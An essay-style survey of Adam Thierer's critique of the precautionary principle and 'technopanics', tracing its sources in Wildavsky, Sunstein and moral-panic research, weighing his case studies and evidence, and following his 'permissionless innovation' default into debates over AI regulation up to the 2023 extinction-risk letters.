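# Adam Thierer's critique of the precautionary principle and of technopanics

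## Before 2012: the precautionary principle, its critics and the study of moral panics

Adam Thierer is an American technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, and previously worked at the Mercatus Center of George Mason University. He argues that inflated fears drive debates about information technology and lead to rules that block new tools until someone proves them safe. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), written for a law journal, he combined a critique of the precautionary principle, which grew out of disputes over nuclear power, chemicals and new drugs, with sociological research on moral panics. Moral panics are waves of public alarm that treat a group or practice as a threat to society.

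### Two versions of the principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that possible serious harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. A forerunner shaped German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. By 2003, when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein surveyed the field in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, inconsistent versions of the principle appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

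Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version applies only to grave threats, lets states consider the cost of a measure, and does not require bans.

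The standard strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), one of the conveners, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, any activity that "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever wants to carry out the activity, rather than the public, must bear the burden of proof. The conveners wanted this shift because, they wrote, risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and when damage follows, the victims have the difficult task of proving what caused it.

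If a solvent gives rats tumors at high doses and there is no evidence either way about people, a regulator may restrict it under Principle 15 without waiting for human evidence. The regulator still has to argue that the threat is serious and the restriction worth its cost. Under the Wingspread Statement, the manufacturer has to make the case for the solvent, and precautionary measures should be taken until it does. The signatories did not specify which measures or how much proof would suffice, and they also wanted decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives.

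Critics usually attack a stricter version of the principle. Ronald Bailey, a journalist whom Thierer quotes, summed it up in 1999 as "anything new is guilty until proven innocent". Thierer defines it similarly, as the idea that policy should keep people from using innovations until the developers prove that they will cause no harm at all. This is stricter than the Wingspread Statement and much stricter than the Rio Declaration.

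### Wildavsky and trial without error

The oldest of these arguments comes from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. He wrote *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, on April 1, 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that the accident, despite appearances, did not refute his thesis that taking no risks is the highest risk of all.

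Wildavsky started from the claim that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, as when scientists reject hypotheses or voters remove bad governments. A rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error stops this learning, because nobody can know in advance how a new thing will turn out. It also reduces safety, which people learn through experience too. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers find and remove faults as experience accumulates, so fewer trials leave more faults in place. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have survived such a rule. More research beforehand does not solve the problem, because showing that no harm will occur requires ruling out one hypothetical danger after another, at great expense.

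Wildavsky expanded the letter's argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). There he attributed the rule to David Pearce, who wanted to keep technologies out of use until somebody had solved the problems they create. Wildavsky also argued that while a new technology waits for clearance, the hazards it might have reduced continue to do harm, a point Thierer would quote at length.

This reflects a contrast between two ways of coping with danger, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience, in the letter, is the capacity to respond to the unexpected "by overcoming difficulties after they occur". The encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, explains what each requires. To anticipate well, a government must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy works without making things worse. Resilience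 requires far less foresight, but it requires a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and organization, that people can use against unexpected dangers. Money spent guarding against one imagined danger reduces that stock. A 1988 review from the Cato Institute called the distinction commonplace among risk managers, who already had their own words for it.

In the letter, Wildavsky called the choice a matter of balance. He wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's power to respond, and that governments should still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted variety of supply. Later writers tend to omit these qualifications.

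The argument for trial and error works best where errors are small, visible and survivable. Builders could learn from a bad early engine, but the lessons of an extinction come too late to save the species. Extinctions and damage to the ozone layer were among the harms that the Wingspread participants listed. Wildavsky observed that "pioneers pay the costs of premature development", which is true of many inventors, but people who live downwind of a factory can be harmed without being pioneers. He knew that somebody always bears the risk and asked who, but the answer does not follow from the case for trial and error alone.

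### Sunstein and the paralyzing principle

Wildavsky complained that precaution holds society back. Sunstein, then at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that the precautionary principle, taken literally, "leads in no direction at all". He called the weak versions "unobjectionable and important" and criticized the strong one, under which a government must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He allowed that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility.

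He argues that the principle forbids any step that carries a possible risk of serious harm, and that regulation is itself such a step. It may deprive people of a benefit, as when a strict approach to medicines keeps a useful drug from the sick. It may push them toward a substitute with dangers of its own. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, which matters for health because poorer people tend to be sicker. So the principle forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between.

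Sunstein illustrated the point with arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might cause over 100 deaths a year. A proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads, through lost income, to one additional death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, and one of the most careful studies put the figure at $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause about 29 deaths at the lowest estimate, 4 at the highest and 13 at $15 million. On balance, the tighter limit could therefore save close to a hundred people a year or kill some twenty more than it saved. Sunstein did not vouch for any of the estimates, and he noted that researchers dispute the link between regulatory spending and mortality. His argument required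 only that the link be plausible, because a plausible risk is enough to trigger the strong principle.

Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor, similarly concluded in 2010 that because every good produces harm somewhere, an absolute precautionary principle would permit no technologies.

Sunstein's other argument is that the principle seems to impose "a burden of proof that cannot be met" if the proponent of an activity must establish its safety. He gave this only a sentence, but other critics emphasized it. According to the notes to Burnett's *Understanding the Precautionary Principle and Its Threat to Human Welfare* (2009), Wildavsky held that one could prove the absence of harm only by showing that the harm would contradict the laws of nature. This argument defeats a demand for certainty, but a law can put the burden on the proponent and still set a standard that can be met. Makers of prescription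 drugs have had to test their products for safety before sale for decades, as Burnett also notes, and new drugs still reach the market.

In the 2003 article, Sunstein used psychology to explain why so many people find the strong principle useful if it forbids everything. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they give more weight to the harm a new product might do than to the good. They wrongly assume that nature is benign. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how improbable a bad outcome is, and overlook the wider effects of a rule. The principle seems to give guidance only because its users notice some of the risks and not the others.

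This is hard to reconcile with Wildavsky's view that the principle stops progress, which implies a strong bias against new things. A rule that forbids every option has no such bias. Both critics can be right only if the bias comes from the people who apply the principle, and showing that requires evidence about how regulators and the public behave.

### Known dangers and new ones

Henry Miller, a former director of the biotechnology office at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Gregory Conko of the Competitive Enterprise Institute offered some evidence of that sort. In an essay on the Hoover Institution's website, they argued that the principle diverts consumers' and officials' attention, along with limited public money, from known and serious threats to health.

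Their main example is drug approval, where a regulator can mistakenly approve a harmful drug or mistakenly reject or delay a useful one. Both mistakes hurt patients, but the official is blamed only for the first. In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine that left a small number of people temporarily paralyzed, and mistakes of that kind bring hearings and headlines. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said he could not find one case in its history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

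Suppose a new drug would prevent 200 deaths a year but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of trials would reveal whether the drug has this side effect. Approving it now carries an expected loss of 100 lives, while waiting would mean 200 preventable deaths, so approval is safer. If the chance of the side effect were one in three, the expected loss from approval would exceed 330 lives, and waiting would be safer. The safer choice depends on comparing these losses, which a strong precautionary principle does not require. The principle would favor delay in both cases if applied to the drug, and approval in both if applied to the delay.

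Miller and Conko's most dramatic case is less certain. They wrote that Peruvian officials, during a budget crisis, cited activists' warnings about carcinogenic by-products to justify no longer chlorinating much of the country's water, and that this helped spread a cholera epidemic that killed at least 11,000 people in Latin America between 1991 and 1996. Joel Tickner, one of the Wingspread participants, and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant disputed the story in 2005 and blamed poor water and sanitation systems. Even if they are right about Peru, chlorination still protects people against cholera in exchange for a small possible cancer risk.

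### What the defenders keep

Defenders can reply that the paralysis argument does not refute the weak version, as Sunstein himself had said. He also granted that precaution can correct for officials who ignore distant risks, and that doubts about the science had held back the public health movement against tobacco for too long. But a principle that only rules out waiting for certainty gives governments little help in choosing what to do. It is harder to find a version that guides their decisions without forbidding everything.

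The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrow version of the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He based it on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His version applies only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Drug approval usually fails the second condition, because a dying patient cares a great deal about the possible gain. Sunstein had objected in 2002 that maximin is a different principle, because people invoke precaution even when the probabilities are known. Gardiner's conditions meet this objection by excluding those cases.

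Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), relied on proportionality instead. This requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Among precautions that pass this test, less costly ones are preferable. The paralysis argument works only if the threshold for applying the principle is so low that every remote side effect of regulation counts as a reason not to regulate. With a higher threshold, the principle still allows some options. If only a credible threat of mass death triggers it, cholera does and traces of chlorine by-products do not, so a city should chlorinate its water.

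Sunstein moved some way in this direction. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he defended maximin for some decisions about such risks. Wildavsky, too, accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. So the critics Thierer relies on most allow precaution against disaster, and their arguments against the strong version of the principle cannot show whether a particular technology could cause one.

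### Moral panics and technopanics

Sunstein traced excessive fear to how individuals think, whereas sociologists had already been studying the role of the press, the clergy and politicians. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the alarm over two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, Stanley Cohen described a recurring sequence, which Thierer quotes. A condition, an episode or a group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" mobilize against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The panic may pass and be forgotten, or it may leave lasting changes in law and social policy.

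In 2008 Alice Marwick, a doctoral candidate at New York University, applied the study of moral panics to technology in *To Catch a Predator?*, which used congressional testimony and press articles to compare two scares about children online. The first, in the mid-1990s, was about pornography. *Time* ran a cover story that drew on a study that put the share of pornographic images online at 83.5 percent. Scholars quickly debunked the figure, but Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, and courts later struck down its ban on "indecent" material. The second scare, a decade later, was about sexual predators on MySpace, then a leading social network. The Deleting Online Predators Act would have made schools and libraries block social networking sites and, by Marwick's reading, wikis and online forums. It won 410 votes in the House of Representatives in 2006 but did not pass the Senate.

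Marwick called such episodes technopanics and identified three characteristics. They focus on new media, which at the time meant computer-based media. They treat young people's use of those media, such as hacking, file-sharing or playing violent games, as a sickness. Finally, the anxiety leads to attempts to control young people or the companies that make the products.

All three marks describe the reaction, and a reaction to a real danger can have all of them. To call it a panic, one must also show that it exceeds the harm, which requires some measure of the harm. Marwick wrote that she was "not primarily concerned with the extent of the purported harms", and she granted that both scares had roots in legitimate concerns. Yet she also judged the furor over MySpace disproportionate because the press had built it from a few sensational cases. She may well have been right, but that judgment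 depends on facts about predators that the theory of panics cannot provide.

Thierer wrote about the paper within six weeks in *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008), a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to internet regulation. He called the paper a masterpiece and saw the same pattern in the continuing campaign against social networks. Marwick had recommended that parents teach teenagers to use the internet responsibly and that legislators drop the bill. Thierer agreed, and urged parents to talk with their children and let "the facts, not fanaticism" guide them.

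## 2012 to 2013: the article on technopanics and threat inflation

In February 2012 the Mercatus Center released a working paper in which Thierer extended his complaint about the MySpace scare to privacy, cybersecurity and corporate mergers. The *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology* published it the next year in nearly the same words. Thierer begins with the logic of fear-based arguments, then discusses the people who spread them and the rules they ask for, and ends with a test for new regulation.

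### Fear appeals

Thierer started from the work of Douglas Walton, a theorist of argumentation, who set out the fear appeal in three lines:

1. A certain situation is frightening to you.
2. If you do A, the bad consequences in that situation will happen to you.
3. Therefore, you should not do A.

Thierer's example was the argument that violent films and games make children violent, so children allowed to play such games will later behave aggressively, and we should therefore not let them play. He raised four objections. First, the premises may lack good evidence, because violence that follows a game need not result from it. Second, upbringing, mental state and family life also affect how a child behaves, and researchers cannot easily separate their effects from those of the game. Third, the premises treat all children alike, although many watch violence without any ill effect. Fourth, the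 conclusion ignores milder remedies. Parents can screen some of what their children see and teach them about the rest, so even if some games harm some children, a ban does not follow.

Most of this criticism concerns the facts, so it doesn't count against a fear appeal whose facts are right. "Don't leave a toddler alone by a swimming pool, because she might drown" has the same three-line form, and it is sound advice. Walton himself held, in *Scare Tactics* (2000), that appeals to fear can be reasonable or fallacious depending on the case.

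Thierer was inconsistent about whether the fear appeals in technology debates are fallacies. He wrote that they "are logical fallacies or based on outright myths", but soon afterwards only that they "may represent" fallacies. The stronger claim would also undermine his own case against precaution, which is a fear appeal. He warned that innovation "would become impossible" if the precautionary principle guided information policy at every turn, and he concluded that governments should not let it. That may be right, but it depends on evidence about the effects of precaution, just as the case against violent games depends on evidence about their effects on children.

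### From fear appeal to technopanic

Marwick's three marks of a technopanic described the public's reaction without comparing it with the danger. Thierer added that comparison by borrowing the idea of threat inflation from foreign policy studies. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall defined threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

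A fear appeal moves people only if they find the situation frightening and believe that it will happen. Inflated language makes both more likely. Thierer collected warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" and a "privacy Chernobyl", and he pointed out that Pearl Harbor and Chernobyl killed people, whereas even the worst data breach poses no direct threat to life. Once enough people believe the inflated threat, the press, the public and politicians demand action. Thierer defines a true panic by the attempt to demonize a technology and then control it.

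Thierer found the same habit in business disputes. When AOL and Time Warner announced their merger in 2000, one columnist wrote of "new totalitarianisms". By January 2003 the merged company had reported losses of $99 billion, and it later dropped AOL from its name.

### The cases

The 1995 scare over online pornography is the only one of Thierer's main cases that produced a federal law, the Communications Decency Act. The discredited figure of 83.5 percent came from Martin Rimm, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher. Members of Congress waved the *Time* article around the Capitol and quoted Rimm's statistics. The figure clearly helped the bill advance, but that does not make the underlying worry baseless, since children could find pornography online whatever its share of all images.

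Thierer described the fear appeal behind the MySpace scare as the argument that predators are lurking everywhere online and "could get to your kids and abuse them" if you let your children use social networks, so you should keep them off. Several state attorneys general wanted mandatory age checks, and 410 members of the House voted for the Deleting Online Predators Act. Thierer countered with a federal estimate that only 115 of 150,200 abductions in a year, or about one in 1,300, fitted the pattern parents fear most, in which a stranger snatches a child and takes them miles away.

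The estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. Finkelhor, Hammer and Sedlak (2002), in *Nonfamily Abducted Children*, derived the 115 from police cases in 1997, six years before MySpace opened. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 60 to 170, and they included kidnappings by slight acquaintances. The larger number also leaves out children whom nobody missed. According to *Children Abducted by Family Members*, it is the sum of 33,000 children taken by people outside the family and 117,200 taken by relatives, counting only those whose caretakers were alarmed and looked for them. Including the others gives about 262,000 abductions and lowers the share to 0.044 percent, which helps Thierer's argument.

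Measuring the danger by abductions does not help Thierer's argument. A predator who meets a teenager online can abuse her without a stereotypical kidnapping, or without abducting her at all. Finkelhor and colleagues estimated 58,200 abductions by people outside the family, most of them shorter and less extreme than the 115 stereotypical kidnappings. In nearly half of the 58,200, the perpetrator sexually assaulted the child. The estimate cannot show how many such crimes began online, but it does show that there can be a lot of abuse even when stereotypical kidnappings are few.

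A later count is better evidence that social networks did not bring a wave of kidnappings. The magazine Reason reported a federal estimate of 105 stereotypical kidnappings, 65 of them by strangers, in the year to September 2011, when social networks were an ordinary part of teenage life. Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak (2016), in *Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011*, found that 92 percent of the victims came back alive, compared with 57 percent in 1997, and that technologies such as cell phones and the internet helped police solve the crimes against two-thirds of the victims.

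The cybersecurity case began in November 2011, when a blogger reported that Russian hackers had broken into a water utility in Springfield, Illinois, and made a pump fail. A state intelligence center issued a report on the intrusion, *The Washington Post* picked up the story, and Representative Jim Langevin, who was sponsoring a bill to extend regulation of private utilities, called it "a real wakeup call". Federal investigators then found that there had been no attack. A contractor traveling in Russia had logged on to check the plant's systems, and the pump had failed for an unrelated electrical-mechanical reason. This false alarm does not prove that water systems were safe from real hackers.

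Gmail is Thierer's favorite example of adaptation. In 2004 Google offered a gigabyte of free storage when Yahoo, the market leader, offered less than ten megabytes. Google funded this with advertisements matched to keywords in each message. Privacy advocates objected that Google would read people's mail and campaigned to ban the practice. Lawmakers did not act, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using the service. Thierer attributes this to users learning that software, not people, read their messages. His evidence shows that a ban would have deprived many people of something they wanted. It is less clear that the critics were wrong about privacy, since people may use a service while disliking its terms, and Google stopped using the content of emails to target advertisements in 2017.

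None of these fears came true, at least in the form Thierer describes, which is probably why they are in the article. He chose them to illustrate threat inflation and included no comparable case in which an early warning about a technology proved correct. The examples show that alarm can exceed the evidence and still win 410 votes, but they cannot support his broader conclusion that "most fears" about new information technologies rest on fallacies and inflated threats. To support that, he would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out.

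### Why pessimism spreads

Thierer gave six reasons why pessimism dominates these debates, besides the fact that people are generally bad at judging risk. Parents distrust what their children enjoy, which David Finkelhor, who co-wrote the kidnapping estimates, called "juvenoia". People remember the past as better than it was. Bad news sells. Advocacy groups, vendors and rival companies profit from alarm, as when sellers of age-verification software urged lawmakers to require it. Intellectuals look down on popular tastes. And people tend to think that media influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. These forces strengthen one another in a fear cycle. Researchers and activists raise an alarm, the press repeats the most frightening findings, politicians take up the cause to appear concerned, and funders pay for more research on the supposed problem,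 which starts the cycle again.

The account is plausible, but people can also profit from an alarm that is true. It also does not explain why panics end. Thierer suggested that people may get used to a technology, or that new fears crowd out old ones, and he left the question to future study. A panic might also end because companies changed their products in response, in which case the alarm did some good.

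### Four responses to risk

Thierer arranged the possible responses to a technological risk on a scale from prohibition to adaptation. He identified prohibition with the precautionary principle. Anticipatory regulation, the next response on the scale, limits a technology without banning it, for example through licensing or restrictive default settings. Resilience (he writes "resiliency") comes third and means preparing people through education, labeling and tools they can use themselves. Adaptation means that people learn to live with a risk through trial and error, habit and social norms.

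Hammers smash fingers and are occasionally used as murder weapons, but societies adapt to these risks and don't require a license to buy one. Thierer accepted that prohibition may be right for uranium, because unrestricted private use could lead to catastrophic loss of life. He thought that most real disputes were about whether to rely on anticipatory regulation or resilience, and that resilience was usually the better choice, partly because digital information is so easy to copy and spread that attempts to control it often fail or cost too much.

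Thierer illustrates resilience with playgrounds. Ellen Sandseter, a Norwegian psychologist, argued that children master fear by gradually climbing higher, and studies found that children hurt in a fall before age nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers. Like Wildavsky's trial and error, this way of learning works only where mistakes are minor. The hammer and uranium examples do not show how bad the online equivalent of a fall can be.

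Thierer wrote that anticipatory regulation "or even prohibition might be advisable in certain limited circumstances", provided there was evidence of clear harm or market failure. This condition fits uranium a little awkwardly, because governments restrict it without waiting for a private owner to hurt anyone. Thierer could fairly reply that the atomic bombs of 1945 made the harm clear. But that reply works only for dangers that have already been demonstrated somewhere, and the precautionary principle is mainly about dangers that have not.

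### The four-step test

For deciding when to regulate, Thierer proposed four steps:

1. Define the problem and establish that there is actual harm or market failure. A feeling that targeted advertising is "creepy" does not count.
2. Check the constitutional limits and weigh the costs of regulation against its benefits. Existing law may be enough. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had used its power over unfair and deceptive practices to impose twenty years of privacy audits on Google and Facebook.
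3. Look for less restrictive measures, especially education and disclosure.
4. If a rule still seems necessary, measure its results and let it expire unless lawmakers can justify keeping it.

The Deleting Online Predators Act would have failed the first step of this test if the harm was kidnapping. If the harm was sexual abuse more broadly, the bill might have passed that step but would have been weak on the third, since schools could teach children to recognize predators without blocking whole categories of websites.

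Thierer's example for the third step complicates his preference for voluntary measures, because the threat of regulation helped produce the one he describes. After customers complained about unexpectedly high phone bills, the Federal Communications Commission hinted at regulation, and wireless companies agreed to warn customers before they exceeded their monthly limits. Thierer preferred this to regulating prices, but admitted that the concession was not "entirely voluntary".

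### How often are alarms false?

The article does not estimate how often warnings prove mistaken. The European Environment Agency published such an estimate in 2013, for health and the environment rather than information technology. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, many of them from a handful of works, including one by Wildavsky, and compared each case with scientific reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization.

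They used a definition from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. A case counted only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent), that the activity did not pose it. Four of the 88 qualified, or about 5 percent:

- the American warning label on saccharin;
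- the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu;
- the long reluctance of American regulators to allow food irradiation;
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned.

The risk was real in about a third of the cases. One was acid rain, which had damaged spruce and fir at high elevations, although some critics had called it harmless to American forests. The science was unsettled in another third. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on and cases in which critics had looked at one danger and overlooked others.

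This weakens the claim that precaution mostly responds to risks that don't exist, because the critics presumably offered their best examples. But Hansen and Tickner went too far in concluding that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted on them, false alarms would be about as common as real risks in their sample. A lasting ban can also prevent people from gathering the experience that would show a product to be safe. Tickner was also not a neutral judge, because he had taken part in the Wingspread meeting. The chapter appeared in European reports that mostly examine warnings governments wrongly ignored, so the reports have the opposite selection problem to Thierer's.

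The swine flu case also shows how hard it is to say which choice is cautious. President Ford wanted to "gamble on the side of caution", and about 40 million Americans received the vaccine. The government suspended the campaign after 107 reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the epidemic never came. Miller and Conko used the same vaccine as an example of a regulator approving a harmful product. The vaccine was both a precaution and a harmful product, which supports Sunstein's point that precautions can carry their own risks.

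The definition leaves out alarms that never led to a rule, so it would exclude most of Thierer's cases. The Deleting Online Predators Act died in the Senate, Gmail went ahead, and the water-pump story proved false. Thierer can answer that panics do damage even without a law, by making people suspicious of one another and distracting them from greater dangers. Hansen and Tickner's own material supports him. After a 1998 study suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, vaccination rates in Britain fell although no authority restricted the vaccine. Yet if most of his panics ended without a rule, they are weak evidence for the article's main warning, that panic leads to precautionary regulation.

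The chapter also challenges Thierer's account of incentives. He quoted the economist Julian Simon, who said that special interests warn of shortages while nobody has the same stake in good news. But companies have a stake in good news about their own products, and Hansen and Tickner cited leaked documents showing that some recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to defend products linked to possible hazards.

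### Children online and cyberattacks since 2013

Strangers online remained a danger after the MySpace scare, but the danger took a different form. According to the FBI, American authorities received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023. In these crimes, criminals obtain sexual images and demand money to keep them private. The FBI connected the crimes with at least 20 suicides. Kidnapping figures could not have revealed this danger, because sextortion doesn't require an abduction. Thierer's preferred remedies can still help, because a teenager who knows how the scheme works and feels able to tell a parent is harder to blackmail. The 2006 bill would have done little about a criminal who contacts a child on a phone at home.

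Mental health has since become the larger controversy. For a 2025 paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who gave up Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who gave up Instagram by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect is real but small, which fits Thierer's suspicion of dramatic claims. However, the participants were adults, so the result may not hold for thirteen-year-olds.

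Thierer acknowledged that some cyberattacks had already happened and that others "will likely occur", but he objected to comparing them with disasters that killed people. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. In 2025 King's College Hospital's managers confirmed that a long wait for a test result during the disruption had contributed to a patient's death. Another attack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, estimated the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion.

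These losses are still far smaller than those at Pearl Harbor, where more than 2,400 Americans died, so Thierer was right to reject the analogy. He was less right to treat attacks on networks as different in kind from physical harm. He could point out that the hospitals and the carmaker recovered, as his argument for resilience would predict. But the patient did not recover, and by Thierer's own test this is the sort of evidence a government needs before it requires hospital suppliers to meet security standards in advance.

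## 2014 to 2024: from internet policy to artificial intelligence

The 2013 article gave regulators a test to apply before they act. In the book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer went further and proposed "innovation allowed" as the default for all new technologies. Under this default, people may experiment with new products and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Society can address any problems later. Thierer and others then applied the default to artificial intelligence, where critics fear irreversible harms.

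### The default and the burden of proof

Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an activity, whereas the Wingspread Statement put it on those who want to carry out the activity. The difference matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a product is, because a strong precautionary principle then keeps the product off the market, while permissionless innovation allows it to be sold.

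Thierer's main evidence is the internet. Until 1989 the American authorities prohibited commercial use of the network, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to send email for profit over its predecessor, the ARPAnet. Once the restrictions ended, people created online shops, search engines and social networks without asking permission. His clearest example of the harm from seeking permission is Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone service. The company asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it, and the commission agreed after 18 months. Skype, whose foreign founders had not asked, gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually shut down. The story comes from the company's own lawyer, and Skype may have had other advantages, but it shows that waiting for permission can harm a company even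 when regulators grant it.

Thierer concluded from such cases that if governments base policy on fear of the worst, "best-case scenarios will never come about". Elsewhere in the book he wrote only that "many" of them would not come about. That claim is easier to defend, because aviation regulators plan for crashes in great detail and air travel still became cheap and common.

The default leaves several ways to deal with harm. Under tort law, a company needs no permission to sell a risky product, but it must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. Courts can also hold companies to their contracts, and laws against trespass and "peeping Toms" can cover a drone at a bedroom window. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices. If lawmakers still want a new rule for a technology, Thierer would have it expire within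 two years unless they renew it.

Most of these remedies apply after harm has occurred. Thierer also wrote that policymakers should not restrict a technology in advance without "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". Taken literally, this places on regulators the kind of impossible burden of proof that Sunstein found the strong precautionary principle places on innovators, because regulators cannot produce evidence of actual harm from a product that nobody has used. In the second edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), Thierer was more flexible, calling the default an "aspirational goal" and accepting that a rigorous benefit-cost analysis could justify precaution. In a 2017 blog post, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, he conceded that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest.

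Thierer applied the argument to data collection in *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem* (2014). Edith Ramirez, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had said that companies should not keep personal information just in case it proved useful, because information they never collect cannot be misused. Thierer saw this as presuming new services harmful until they were proven safe. In the book, he answered that companies had built spam filters, translation tools and traffic services by finding new uses for data they already had. Both points were correct, but neither Ramirez nor Thierer supplied figures to show whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits of reuse.

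### Applying the default to AI

In 2013 Thierer published *Planning for Hypothetical Horribles in Tech Policy Debates*, a mock list of 21 technological fears, including that robots would take everyone's jobs and then enslave people. He treated AI more seriously in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017), a Mercatus Center paper with Andrea Castillo O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell. They argued that AI was too young for precautionary rules aimed at fears about jobs, inequality and physical safety, and they recommended patience and the same default that had served the internet.

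Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reached the same position as Thierer in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They favored an "innovation principle", under which government should encourage innovations because the vast majority are beneficial and pose little risk. That generalization may well be true, but it is weak evidence about any particular innovation. A regulator who knows that most new chemicals are harmless still has reason to test one that resembles a known poison.

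Thierer gave his fullest reasons for opposing precaution as the default for AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He argued that developers constantly revise algorithms, so they find and correct most faults once the algorithms are in use, and that rules written in advance may target problems that never arise and miss those that do. He preferred lawsuits, product recalls, consumer protection law and "soft law", meaning voluntary standards and guidance. But he accepted precaution as the right default for autonomous weapons, and thought police use of some profiling algorithms might already justify it too.

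A year later he addressed the claim that AI could threaten human survival. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, he opposed a worldwide AI regulator and called for continuous communication among countries, developers and professional bodies. According to the institute's summary, bans and pauses are largely futile because many nations will not agree to them and no major power will hold back while its adversaries advance.

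This objection concerns enforcement, so it would apply even if AI were as dangerous as the most worried researchers believe. It is strongest against a pause by one country. The study also says treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons, so rival powers sometimes accept limits.

### The AI technopanic

Two open letters in spring 2023 drew newspaper coverage to the fear that AI could cause human extinction. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive,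 Sam Altman.

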